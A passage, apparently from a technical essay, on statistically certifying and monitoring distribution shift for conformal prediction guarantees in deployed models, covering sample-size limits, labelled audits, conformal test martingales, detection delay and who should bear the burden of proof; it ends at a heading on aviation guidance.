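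Suppose the inputs are divided into far more than n² equal cells, and the system fails in a random 10% of them. In deployment, 14% of inputs land in the failing cells, so the failure rate rises from 10% to 14%, as in the running case, while the total variation distance is only 0.04. The calibration labels show which cells fail among those containing calibration inputs, but almost no deployment input lands in one of those cells. Without deployment labels, the shifted and unshifted cases look the same, and no test can detect the shift with more than trivial power. This is a covariate shift, because the correct answer for each input hasn't changed. The earlier impossibility result for unlabelled data concerned concept shift, and this example shows that assuming only the inputs have changed does not by itself solve the problem.

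It is often reasonable to assume that real failures aren't scattered like this. A support chatbot that fails on one question about refunds probably fails on similar questions, so a developer who has seen enough calibration cases would then know roughly where the failures are. But the developer has to defend this assumption about the system, because it doesn't always hold. Small adversarial changes to images, for example, can produce nearly identical inputs that get different results.

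Assuming only that the distributions have densities is not enough to certify closeness. Devroye and Györfi show that a histogram converges in total variation to any density as the sample grows. But the developer has a fixed sample, and if M tiny intervals replace the M points, deployment has a density and its sample can still look uniform.

A useful assumption has to say how smooth the densities are, for example through a *Lipschitz* bound, which limits how fast a density can change from one input to the next. Devroye and Lugosi, in *Almost Sure Testability of Classes of Densities*, ask which properties an analyst can test with only finitely many wrong verdicts as data accumulate. A Lipschitz bound with a stated constant is testable in this sense, but the claim that some such constant exists is not. Even for a stated constant, the analyst never knows whether the last wrong verdict has already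 happened. A developer with 1,000 cases must therefore get the constant from knowledge of the application. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* similarly notes that useful confidence bands for curves usually require a restriction on smoothness or shape.

Once the developer has assumed smoothness, the test's power depends on how much difference it should tolerate. In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) study tests of whether data approximately fit a given distribution. As the accepted neighbourhood around that distribution grows, the test loses power to detect distributions outside it. They work out the best possible trade-off for several models, including smooth densities, and find that the classical chi-squared statistic is not the best choice for these tests.

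The number of features matters too. With ten bins per feature, four features make 10,000 cells, which may be manageable, but 20 features make 10²⁰. A text embedding usually has hundreds of coordinates.

### The price with finitely many categories

Total variation can be certified if there are only k categories, such as ticket topics. Computer scientists have worked out how the required sample size grows with k. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021), an equality test must, with high probability, accept identical distributions and reject those at least ε apart. If the sample is large enough to meet both requirements, passing the test is evidence of closeness, because the test would probably have rejected a shift of ε or more. A *tolerant* test must also accept distributions that differ by a small amount ε₁, and is required to reject only those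 at least ε₂ apart.

The required numbers of cases, ignoring constant factors, are:

- for an equality test with a known calibration distribution, √k/ε²
- for an equality test with samples from both distributions, the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3)
- for a tolerant test, the equality figure for ε₂ plus between k/log k and k times the larger of r and r², where r = ε₁/ε₂²

In these formulas, ε is the sum of the absolute differences between category probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. Canonne and colleagues left open the gap between k/log k and k. Valiant and Valiant had already shown that k/log k is the right order when ε₁ and ε₂ are constants and ε₁ is a fixed fraction of ε₂.

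The table shows these for 10,000 categories. The middle column uses only the dependence on k, and the last column uses a margin of 0.02 in total variation, so ε is 0.04.

| Test, k = 10,000 | Dependence on k alone | Margin of 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equality, calibration distribution known | 100 | 62,500 |
| Equality, both distributions sampled | 460 | 62,500 |
| Tolerant, accepting distances up to half the margin | 1,100 | 230,000 to 1.6 million |

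These are orders of magnitude, and the true constants could change them a lot. The first column is still surprising, because a few hundred cases can't cover 10,000 categories. The test works by counting matches, which are pairs of cases, one from each sample, that fall in the same category. With 460 cases on each side there are about 212,000 pairs, and if all categories are equally likely, about 21 of them match. For each category, the statistic computes (X − Y)² − X − Y from the two samples' counts, X and Y, and rescales the result. It then adds up the results for all categories. Subtracting X and Y removes the part of the squared difference that chance alone would produce, so the sum is about zero on average when the distributions are equal.

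By Canonne and colleagues' result, an equality test with a margin of 0.02 also accepts distributions up to about 0.002 apart, with the same order of sample size. But a real deployment could easily differ from calibration by 0.01, which is within the margin, and still fail. To pass such deployments reliably, the developer needs the tolerant test, which requires a larger sample.

*Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* (Barron, 1989) shows another weakness of tests with far fewer cases than categories. If the number of categories grows faster than the sample, no sequence of tests comparing the sample with a known distribution makes both false alarms and missed shifts exponentially rare for all shifts of a given size. This count leaves out categories that together hold a negligible share of the probability.

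This also means that a test can need far fewer cases than the number of categories suggests. Suppose a support system has 10,000 topics but 100 of them make up nearly all tickets. If the calibration distribution is known, an equality test at the same margin needs on the order of 6,250 cases instead of 62,500. With infinitely many categories, no error bound can be fixed in advance for every distribution, but *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) derives bounds on the total variation error that the analyst can compute from the sample itself. Such a bound can be small when a few categories dominate. It can't be informative when almost every case is unique, as with free text, for the reason explained in the M-point example.

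Comparing the mix of categories also misses changes within each category. A certificate that the mix of topics has changed by at most 0.02 limits the loss of coverage to 2 percentage points only if the failure rate within each topic is unchanged. If refund questions have become harder but no more common, the certificate is still correct, but coverage may have fallen by far more than that.

### The distances that samples can certify

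The MMD has the opposite problem. Gretton and colleagues prove that, with a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1 and n cases on each side, the MMD between the samples is within

4/√n + √(4 ln(40)/n)

of the true MMD at least 95% of the time. The bound holds for every pair of distributions and in any number of dimensions. With 10,000 cases a side it is about 0.078, and with 100,000 it is about 0.025. It is cautious, and kernel equivalence tests can get by with less data, but it needs no assumption except independent cases.

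In the example with a billion random points, the true MMD is typically below 0.0001, so a certificate of closeness in MMD would be correct even though the total variation distance is 1. The certificate would not limit the loss of coverage. Zhou and colleagues chose the MMD for their closeness test partly because total variation often can't be estimated reliably without extra structural assumptions. That makes sense for their purpose, but a developer with a coverage claim needs a distance that bounds the change in the failure rate.

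| Quantity | Can samples certify that it is small? | Does a small value limit the loss of coverage? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD between inputs | Yes | No |
| Total variation between inputs | Only with assumptions | Only under covariate shift |
| Total variation between whole cases | Only with assumptions, even with labels | Yes |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between scores | Yes, with deployment labels | Yes |
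| Failure rate in deployment | Yes, with deployment labels | Yes, directly |

For raw data, the developer can't certify any distance that bounds coverage. The developer can certify one for the distribution of scores, because each score is a single number. Coverage depends only on whether the score is at or below a threshold, so the developer can ignore finer differences between the distributions. But the developer needs the true outcomes to compute deployment scores.

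### What certification costs with labels in hand

With labelled cases from both calibration and deployment, the developer can use the *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* to bound the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For n independent scores from any distribution, the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the true one exceeds t with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Massart proved this sharp form in 1990, and Devroye and Lugosi use it.

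The true distance is at most the observed distance plus the error of each sample. To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer allows each sample a 2.5% risk, which gives an error of √(ln(80)/(2n)) per sample. Certifying a distance below 0.02 would take about 22,000 cases a side even if the observed distance were zero, because the two errors must add up to less than 0.02. Since two real samples never match perfectly, the developer needs about 50,000 cases a side for an 80% chance of success when nothing has shifted.

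If the calibration sample is large enough that its error is negligible, the minimum falls to about 4,600 labelled deployment cases, and reaching 80% power takes about 15,000.

All this work produces an indirect bound on a quantity that the developer could have measured. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, note that anyone with a held-out set can check the coverage of any prediction method empirically. For a deployment, the held-out set has to come from deployment, and the audit goes like this:

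1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, such as 12%, and the number of cases to label.
2. Draw that many cases at random from the traffic that the claim covers.
3. Find the true outcome of each and count the scores above the calibrated threshold.
4. Compute a 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate, and accept the claim if it is below 12%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval is a suitable method for step 4. Coppola and Mazo give it as an example of an interval whose confidence level holds for every true rate. Its upper limit is the highest failure rate at which a count as low as the one observed would still occur at least 5% of the time. With 1,550 cases, the number the previous section gave for 80% power, the deployment passes if at most about 164 cases (10.6%) fail. If the true rate is 14%, as in the running case, the deployment passes less than once in 10,000 audits.

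| Claim | Labelled deployment cases | Labelled calibration cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance below 0.02 | at least 22,000 | at least 22,000 |
| Failure rate below 12%, when it is 10% | about 1,550 | none |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance below 0.001 | at least 8.8 million | at least 8.8 million |
| Failure rate below 0.2%, when it is 0.1% | about 10,000 | none |

The audit needs less data because it checks one threshold instead of all of them and has to allow for error in only one sample. The difference is greatest for rare failures, where bounding the distance is infeasible and an audit is feasible but still needs a lot of data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov certificate has the advantage of covering every target level at once, so a developer who serves some customers at 90% coverage and others at 95% could use it for both.

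The audit also works for every kind of shift, but it needs independent cases (or a correction for dependence) and labels of the same standard as those that define failure in the claim.

A developer with 1,550 labelled deployment cases may not need the old guarantee. Recalibrating on them gives a new threshold with 90% average coverage, and with 95% probability the failure rate at that threshold will be below about 11.3%. This is usually a better use of the labels than checking the old threshold, unless the developer has to show that a system already in service has met its original guarantee.

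The audit certifies an average failure rate. Lee and Barber study the harder problem of finding a confidence interval for the average outcome at a given input, here the failure rate on one particular kind of question. If the inputs effectively take more than n² different values, almost none repeats in a sample of size n, and no interval valid for every distribution can become narrow. With M equally likely values, where M is well below n², the best possible width is of the order of M^(1/4)/√n. For 10,000 kinds of question and 1,550 labels, this is about 0.25, again ignoring constants. A width of 0.02 would take about 250,000 labels. So even if an audit supports the claim that the system fails on less than 12% of questions, the system could still fail on every question of some rare kind.

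### When labels are late, costly or missing

Some true outcomes arrive late. If it takes 60 days to learn whether an answer about a refund was right, an audit today describes the traffic of two months ago. Applying it to the present assumes that nothing important has changed since. Tests on unlabelled data can provide some evidence about those two months, with the limits described earlier.

The labels that arrive first can also be unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of tickets are settled within a week, and the system fails on 10% of those and 30% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 14%, but an audit of the settled tickets would estimate 10% and would probably pass. The developer should choose the sample first and wait for all its outcomes, or count the missing ones as failures.

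Labels can also be costly. At ten minutes each, 1,550 labels take an expert about 260 hours. *Prediction-powered* estimates reduce this by adding an automatic grader, such as another language model that predicts whether each answer is a failure. The grader judges all the deployment cases, and people label a random subset. The estimated failure rate is

(average prediction over all cases) + (average of outcome minus prediction over the labelled cases)

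The second term corrects the grader's average error, so the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. A good grader makes the estimate more precise, because the correction varies less from case to case than the outcomes do.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, and the grader also flags 10% of cases but is wrong on 5% of all cases. The variance of each outcome is then 0.09, and the variance of each correction is 0.05. With very many graded cases, the developer needs about 56% as many labels as without the grader for the same precision. Multiplying the predictions by a suitable weight in both terms lowers this share to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Here ρ is 0.72 and the share is 48%, so roughly 750 labels are enough instead of 1,550.

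Without the weight, a worse grader can increase the number of labels needed. If it is wrong on 15% of cases, the estimate needs two-thirds more labels than simple counting. With the best weight, the grader saves about 3% of the labels, which is hardly worth the effort.

The labels for the correction must come from deployment. A developer who measures the grader's errors on calibration data and applies the correction to deployment assumes that those errors haven't changed, which can fail in the same way as the original guarantee. If the chatbot and the grader both still use the outdated 30-day refund period, the grader will mark the chatbot's wrong answers as correct. A correction based on calibration labels would leave the estimate at 10%, and the developer would need deployment labels to detect the problem.

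For some systems, the developer never sees the outcomes that matter. A bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. Auditing approved loans, however many, doesn't reveal the failure rate among rejected applicants. Where the stakes allow, the bank can approve a small random share of the applications it would normally reject and record which applicants repay. Where this is impossible, or where even experts can't tell which answer is right, the developer can make only a conditional claim, such as that the failure rate stays below 12% if the mix of topics has changed by at most 0.02 and the failure rate within each topic is the same as in calibration. Samples can support the first condition, but without outcomes, the second rests on what the developer knows about the system and its users.

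## Tests repeated during deployment

A developer who tests 1,000 tickets from the first week of use learns only about that week. If the company changes its refund period in month four, a test at launch can't detect it. To support a claim about a year of deployment, the developer therefore needs either an argument that nothing important will change or repeated tests on new data.

Repeating the same test during deployment increases the chance of a false alarm. If a developer with a very large calibration set runs an equality test at the 5% level on each week's new tickets, and nothing ever shifts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Pooling all the data so far reduces this risk but doesn't bring it down to 5%. A z-test repeated at ten equally spaced points as the data accumulate raises a false alarm about 19% of the time. Farran (2026) points out in *When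 Your Model Stops Working* that any fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream eventually raises a false alarm, even if the model is perfectly stable.

A Bonferroni correction over 52 weeks lowers the level of each test to about 0.1%. With 200 tickets a week, this reduces one test's power to detect the running case's shift from about 80% to 32%. If the deployment has no fixed end, the developer has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried halving the level each time and found that their confidence bound didn't tighten as data accumulated. Reducing the level more slowly worked better but was still too cautious, because the correction doesn't account for how closely successive tests on accumulating data are related.

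### Betting against the null hypothesis

A *test martingale* avoids the problem by measuring evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new case, choose a bet that multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average if the null hypothesis is true.
3. When the case arrives, multiply the wealth by the result.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the acceptable probability of a false alarm. For a = 5%, this is 20.

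By *Ville's inequality*, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a, however long the game lasts. To see why, suppose a is 0.05 and the gambler stops on reaching 20. No bet is favourable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would exceed 1.

To apply this to scores, suppose for now that the developer knows the calibration distribution exactly. For each new score, let p be the probability that a calibration score is lower. Without a shift, p is uniform between 0 and 1, so multiplying the wealth by 1 + η(p − 0.5) is a fair bet for any η between −2 and 2. A gambler who expects scores to rise picks a positive η. With η = 1, successive values of p of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.95 multiply the wealth by 1.4, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.45, taking it from 1 to 1.40, then 1.54, 1.08 and 1.56.

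In the running example, p averages 0.556 after the shift. The best fixed bet, with η about 0.67, increases the wealth by about 1.9% per case, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 160 cases on average. Nobody knows the best bet in advance, so practical methods learn η from earlier cases and take longer.

### Conformal test martingales

The developer doesn't know the calibration distribution, so a *conformal test martingale* gets its p-values by ranking each new score among all scores seen so far, from both calibration and deployment. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality applies at any sample size. *Retrain or not retrain* proposed using such martingales to decide when a deployed model needs retraining.

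*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a common version called the Simple Jumper. It splits the wealth among five values of η between −1 and 1 and moves a little of it between them at every step, so it can adapt when the direction of the shift changes. The Simple Jumper detects only changes in the average p-value, and the paper proposes other betting functions for changes in spread and shape.

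A serious drawback of the growing pool is that shifted scores join it after a shift, making later shifted scores look ordinary. According to *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), after T ordinary and ℓ shifted cases, the p-value is roughly a weighted average of the new score's rank among the ordinary scores, with weight T/(T+ℓ), and its rank among the shifted ones. Only the first rank contains evidence of the shift, and its weight falls as shifted cases accumulate.

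This can prevent detection. Suppose the running case's shift is present from launch and the developer has 100 calibration cases. Even with the best bets of the kind above, the logarithm of the wealth gains only about 1.9 on average over the whole deployment, and an alarm requires ln 20, or about 3.0. With no calibration cases in the pool, the monitor can't detect a shift present from the start, because the deployment cases are exchangeable with one another. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a shift that lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten points, and the martingales didn't grow. When they put 100 ordinary cases first, they detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

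### Keeping the reference set fixed

The natural remedy is to rank new scores only against the calibration set, but chance errors in that set then push every p-value in the same direction. With 200 calibration cases, the average p-value is typically off by about 0.02 even without a shift. If a gambler learned to bet on an error of that size, their wealth would reach 20 after about 1,200 cases, causing a false alarm.

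*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by deducting a penalty from the payoff of each bet. The penalty is proportional to the size of the bet and to ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz bound from the previous section, which holds with probability 1 − δ. The gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than ε.

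The bound ε is large when the calibration set is small. Shaer and colleagues set δ to 10%, which makes ε about 0.087 for 200 cases and 0.039 for 1,000. The shift in the running example changes the average p-value by only 0.056, which is less than 0.087, so with 200 calibration cases the monitor would usually miss it however long it ran. With 1,000, even the best fixed bet would need about 1,600 cases to detect the shift, ten times as many as if the calibration distribution were known. In experiments on corrupted photographs, the method did better than the growing pool only with about 500 or more reference images. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only when the bound ε holds, and the bound can fail with probability up to 10%, so the overall limit is 14.5%.

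Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out exactly how reusing one calibration set makes the ranks depend on each other. For example, 19 calibration scores divide the number line into 20 gaps, and without a shift the first new score is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands in the top gap, that gap was probably wide, so the second score lands there with probability 2/21 instead of 1/20. In general, the t-th new score lands in a given gap with probability (1 + k)/(n + t), where n is the number of calibration scores and k is the number of earlier deployment scores in that gap. Their *predictive rank martingale* accumulates evidence against these probabilities and keeps the chance of any false alarm across the repeated tests to at most 5%.

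They tested the monitors on CIFAR-10 photographs that were severely corrupted from the first image on, using the uncertainty of a classifier's predictions as the score. The table shows how many images each monitor needed to detect 80% of the shifts.

| Monitor | 20 calibration images | 30 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive rank martingale | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Growing pool | 176 | 61 | 40 |
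| Fixed set with tax | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

All these monitors can miss a shift that doesn't move the average p-value. When Kuang and Xia increased the standard deviation of normal scores from 1 to 1.5, all three monitors had almost no chance of detecting the change within 1,000 cases. If high scores are failures, as in the running case, that change raises the failure rate from 10% to about 20%. A version that bets on how far each score lies from the middle detected the change nearly every time, and splitting the wealth between the two versions makes it possible to detect both kinds of shift.

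Another difficulty is that late shifts take longer to detect. Any bet loses wealth on average while nothing has changed, and the gambler has to win it back after the shift. A gambler who places the running case's best bet from launch, and meets the shift after 1,000 ordinary cases, needs about 1,200 more cases, instead of 160, to reach a wealth of 20. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, measured the delay for the taxed monitor with 1,000 reference cases and a shift of one standard deviation. The median delay was 24 cases when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 ordinary cases.

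Their own method divides the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. One of them therefore starts just after the shift, with no earlier losses to recover. On photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, this reduced the median delay from 245 images to 51. False-alarm rates stayed below 5% for every method except the growing pool with 4,000 reference images, which reached 10%.

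Liu and colleagues prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, the delay in detecting a shift must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift, even for a monitor that knows the distributions before and after it. A developer can avoid this growth by limiting only how often false alarms occur on average, but then a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

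The size of the calibration set also limits what any monitor can detect, even one that runs forever. An endless stream reveals the deployment distribution completely, but the developer still has only the calibration cases to compare it with. For normal scores that shift by 0.2, Kuang and Xia's result implies that a monitor whose false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every distribution can detect the shift at most 88% of the time with 200 calibration cases, and at most 64% with 100.

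### A drastic change that leaves the p-values uniform

Conformal monitors see only ranks of scores, so they can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same. In *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), the change is as large as one likes:

1. The input X and outcome Y are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 1/2. The best prediction of Y is therefore X/2.
2. The score is the true density of Y given X. It depends only on the size of the error, Y − X/2.
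3. After 10,000 cases, the mean of X moves to 20 and the mean of Y to 10. Since 10 is half of 20, the errors have the same distribution as before.

In a plot, the old and new cases form two completely separate clusters, but the p-values stay uniform and the martingale falls as it would with no change. No other way of betting on these p-values would detect the change. When both means move to 2 instead, the prediction for an average input is 1 while the average outcome is 2, so the errors shift and the martingale passes 10²⁵⁵.

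Missing a covariate shift that the model handles correctly does not undermine a coverage claim. The scores keep their distribution, so the prediction intervals remain as reliable and as narrow as before, and a developer should not want the monitor to raise an alarm.

That reassurance requires the monitor to use the same score as the guarantee, and computing that score requires true outcomes. The experiments on photographs used the classifier's uncertainty as the score. This needs no labels but, like black-box shift detection, can miss new cases on which the model is confidently wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry also warns that someone who knows the score might design a change that the monitor would miss. A second score, such as the distance from the centre of the old data, would detect the move to (20, 10), but other changes could still go undetected by both scores.

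### Monitors that share their data with the model

Some systems keep updating the model during deployment, and developers may monitor the same errors that drive the updates. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this setup in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series. A small additional model, the adapter, corrects each forecast using recent errors, while a conformal test martingale tests those errors for harmful change.

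Two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are nearly the same and the scores aren't exchangeable. In a simulation with no change in the data and no learning, the martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no targets, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored the guaranteed limit on false alarms in that simulation. Once the adapter was learning, using every 96th score reduced false alarms but no longer guaranteed the limit.

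Adaptation can also hide a real change. After the researchers introduced a lasting change, a related detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the errors of the original, frozen model. It raised no alarms when it monitored the adapted model's errors, because the adapter had absorbed the change. But with feedback that would be available in practice, the adapted model's forecasts were worse than the frozen model's in 29 of 30 comparisons. A developer who updates a model should keep running the frozen version as a reference and measure whether the updates help.

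### Monitoring the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should respond only to harmful changes in the distribution. Their null hypothesis is that the deployment failure rate exceeds the calibration failure rate by no more than a stated tolerance. The monitor computes an upper confidence limit for the calibration rate once, then updates a lower confidence limit for the deployment rate as labels arrive, using a method that stays valid at all times simultaneously. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

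They tried this on prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs, with a target failure rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the heaviest consistently triggered an alarm. On handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image did the most damage, although people barely notice the change. An input monitor could not rank these changes by harm.

The monitor needs true outcomes for at least some deployment cases, though they can arrive late. It also can't reliably detect small increases in the failure rate, and how small depends on the calibration set. If 100 of 1,000 calibration cases fail, the 97.5% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 12%. Adding a tolerance of 2 percentage points puts the alarm threshold at 14%, the failure rate in the running example, so the monitor would rarely raise an alarm however many labels it received.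 A developer can instead test against a fixed ceiling, such as 12%, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow. Detecting a rate of 14% then takes at least about 1,650 labelled cases on average.

When the failure rate can drift, the monitor tracks the average since launch, which makes it slow to detect late changes. If 10% of the first 10,000 labelled cases fail and 14% of later ones do, the average doesn't pass 12% until after another 10,000 cases. Starting a new test at every time step solves this, but it guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

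Later methods try to use fewer labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine an automatic grader's labels with a few true ones in each round, as in the prediction-powered audits of the previous section. Their false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how bad the grader is. They note that monitors with no deployment labels rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the deployed model's confidence matches its accuracy. A shift can break those assumptions just when the monitor is needed. *WATCH* adjusts to mild covariate shifts and raises alarms for more serious ones. It also aims to tell covariate shifts from concept shifts, which again requires outcomes.

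### What a silent monitor shows

A monitor that hasn't raised an alarm has failed to reject its null hypothesis. Like a pass on a single test, this is evidence against a particular shift only to the extent that the monitor has power to detect that shift. With 200 calibration cases and the shift in the running example, power is capped at 88%, so the absence of an alarm favours "no shift" by at most about 8 to 1, however long the monitor runs.

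The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence against a recent shift than against an older one. When a shift of one standard deviation followed 4,000 ordinary cases, Liu and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm within 72 cases 90% of the time. If it has raised no alarm so far, a shift of that size probably didn't begin more than 72 cases ago, but it could have begun ten cases ago. When outcomes arrive late, an error-rate monitor leaves a longer recent period unchecked, as an audit does.

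A developer who cites a monitor's lack of alarms as evidence should therefore state which shifts the monitor would detect, how often and how quickly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that methods of this kind had not yet been applied to judging evidence for AI governance, so there is no established standard for such a statement.

### How detection delay limits harm

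A known detection delay supports a claim about how much harm a shift can do before someone responds. The expected number of extra failures is the number of cases handled before the alarm multiplied by the rise in the failure rate.

Suppose the calibration failure rate is known to be 10%, the developer labels every case, and the shift is present from launch. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit that eventually detects the shift then has an average delay of at least ln 20 divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old failure rates.

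| Failure rate after the shift | Minimum average delay | Extra failures in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 1,420 cases | 28 |
| 14% | 370 cases | 15 |
| 30% | 20 cases | 4 |

Halving the rise in the failure rate roughly quadruples the detection delay, so the mildest shift above the tolerance does the most total harm. A developer who reports the delay only for a severe shift understates that harm. The claim should cover every shift above the tolerance and use the largest product of delay and rise. The monitor is designed not to raise an alarm for shifts below the tolerance, so the extra failures they cause continue for as long as the system runs.

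These numbers are the best case. If the developer labels one case in 20, a rise to 14% goes undetected for at least 7,400 cases and causes about 300 extra failures. If the system handles 500 cases a day and outcomes take 60 days, another 30,000 cases pass before the outcomes are known, with 1,200 more failures. Further failures occur between the alarm and the fix. A shift that comes later in deployment also takes longer to detect. After 4,000 ordinary cases, Liu and colleagues' lower bound on the delay for a rise to 14% is on the order of 1,400 labelled cases instead of 370.

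A developer can't use the average delay to support a limit on harm if the monitor sometimes never raises an alarm. The developer can instead state a probability, such as a 90% chance of an alarm within 2,000 cases, and has to plan separately for the other 10%, for example with scheduled audits.

When failures are rare, the delay is long even though there are few extra failures. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes at least 7,700 labelled cases on average, during which about eight extra failures occur. A company could accept eight extra wrong answers about refunds, but probably not eight extra failures that injure people.

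## Who should carry the burden of proof

A null hypothesis stands until the data overturn it, so the choice of null determines the result when there are too few data. An equality test starts by assuming that deployment matches calibration, so a developer who knows little about deployment keeps the guarantee. An equivalence test starts by assuming a mismatch, so the same developer loses the guarantee without a sceptic having to produce any evidence.

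In the running case, both tests compare the difference between the two samples' average scores with a threshold, and only the threshold differs. At the 5% level, a difference passes the equality test if it is below 1.96 standard errors, and it passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 if it is below 0.2 minus 1.645 standard errors.

| Cases per side | Largest difference the equality test passes | Largest difference the equivalence test passes |
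| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.28 | none |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 650 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The two tests agree at about 650 cases a side. With less data, the equality test is far more lenient, and with more it is stricter, because it starts to reject shifts that the margin allows. So the dispute about the burden of proof mostly concerns deployments with little data.

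### What each default costs

Suppose a support system will handle 100,000 tickets, and the company running it has 100 cases in each sample. If scores have risen by 0.2 and the company relies on the old guarantee, customers get 4,000 extra wrong answers. If the company gives up the guarantee, it spends $20,000 on labels and recalibration, which brings the failure rate back to 10%.

Let π be the probability of the shift before the test, L the total cost of the extra wrong answers, and W the $20,000. The equality test passes 95% of unshifted deployments and 71% of shifted ones. The equivalence test passes none, so the company always recalibrates. The expected costs are:

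- equality test: 0.71 × π × L + (0.05 × (1 − π) + 0.29 × π) × W
- equivalence test: W

| Cost of one wrong answer | The equality test is cheaper if the probability of a shift is below |
| --- | --- |
| $10 | 57% |
| $100 | 7% |
| $1,000 | 0.7% |

Presuming that nothing has changed is therefore reasonable when a shift is unlikely, errors do little harm and a new guarantee is expensive. When a company moves a medical product into a new country, a shift is likely and errors can do serious harm, whether or not a new guarantee is expensive.

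Neither default makes the best use of the data. If no shift and a rise of 0.2 in the average score are the only possibilities, and are equally likely, a company with 100 calibration cases, 100 deployment cases and a cost of $10 per error should keep the guarantee when the observed rise is below 0.10. At $100 per error, it should keep the guarantee only if the deployment scores average at least 0.19 lower than the calibration scores. But this calculation needs a prior probability and a price for each error, and the developer and the people the errors would harm may not agree on either. A regulator who can't settle those numbers case by case has to pick a default.

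### Drugs and pollution

Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the applicant. To get a generic drug approved on the basis of bioequivalence, the manufacturer normally has to show that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its product's average blood levels to the original's lies entirely between 80% and 125%, for both the total amount absorbed and the peak concentration. If the study is too small, the interval is too wide and the application fails.

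A small study can meet this standard. If each volunteer takes both products, measurements within one person vary by about 30%, and the true ratio is 95%, a study needs about 40 volunteers for 80% power. The number is small because researchers measure the relevant quantity directly under controlled conditions. In deployment, the closest equivalent is an audit of labelled cases, and comparing inputs is a much weaker substitute. Even in drug studies, the inference from equal blood levels to equal effects on patients relies on pharmacology, not on the test.

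Environmental statisticians also argued in the 1980s about who should carry the burden of proof. The biostatistician Irwin Bross argued in *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard* (1985) that showing something is safe takes much more evidence than showing it is hazardous. Steven Millard took up the comparison in *Proof of Safety vs Proof of Hazard* (1987).

In the running case, the asymmetry seems to come from the sizes of the effects rather than the direction of the test. Ruling out a rise of 0.2 takes only slightly more data than detecting one. But people who look for hazards often find large ones, while people who claim safety have to rule out small ones. Detecting a rise of 0.5 takes about 63 cases a side, and ruling out a rise of 0.107 takes about 1,500. A sceptic who has to prove harm can therefore do so quickly if the harm is severe, but may never manage it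 if the harm is moderate.

US guidance on groundwater near waste sites shifts the burden of proof partway through. During routine monitoring, the null hypothesis is that the water is clean, and the regulator needs evidence of contamination. Once contamination is established and the operator has begun to clean up, the null hypothesis is that the water still exceeds the standard, and the operator has to show otherwise. For routine monitoring, the Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 guidance also recommends tests with enough power to detect a rise of three standard deviations at least 55% to 60% of the time, and a rise of four at least 80% to 85% of the time. This keeps an operator from benefiting from the presumption that the water is clean by using a test that would miss almost any contamination.

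A rule for AI systems could copy both features. A deployment could keep its guarantee by default as long as its monitor has stated power and raises no alarm. After an alarm, a change of model or a move to new users, the developer would have to prove that the deployment data are close to the calibration data.

### What aviation guidance asks for

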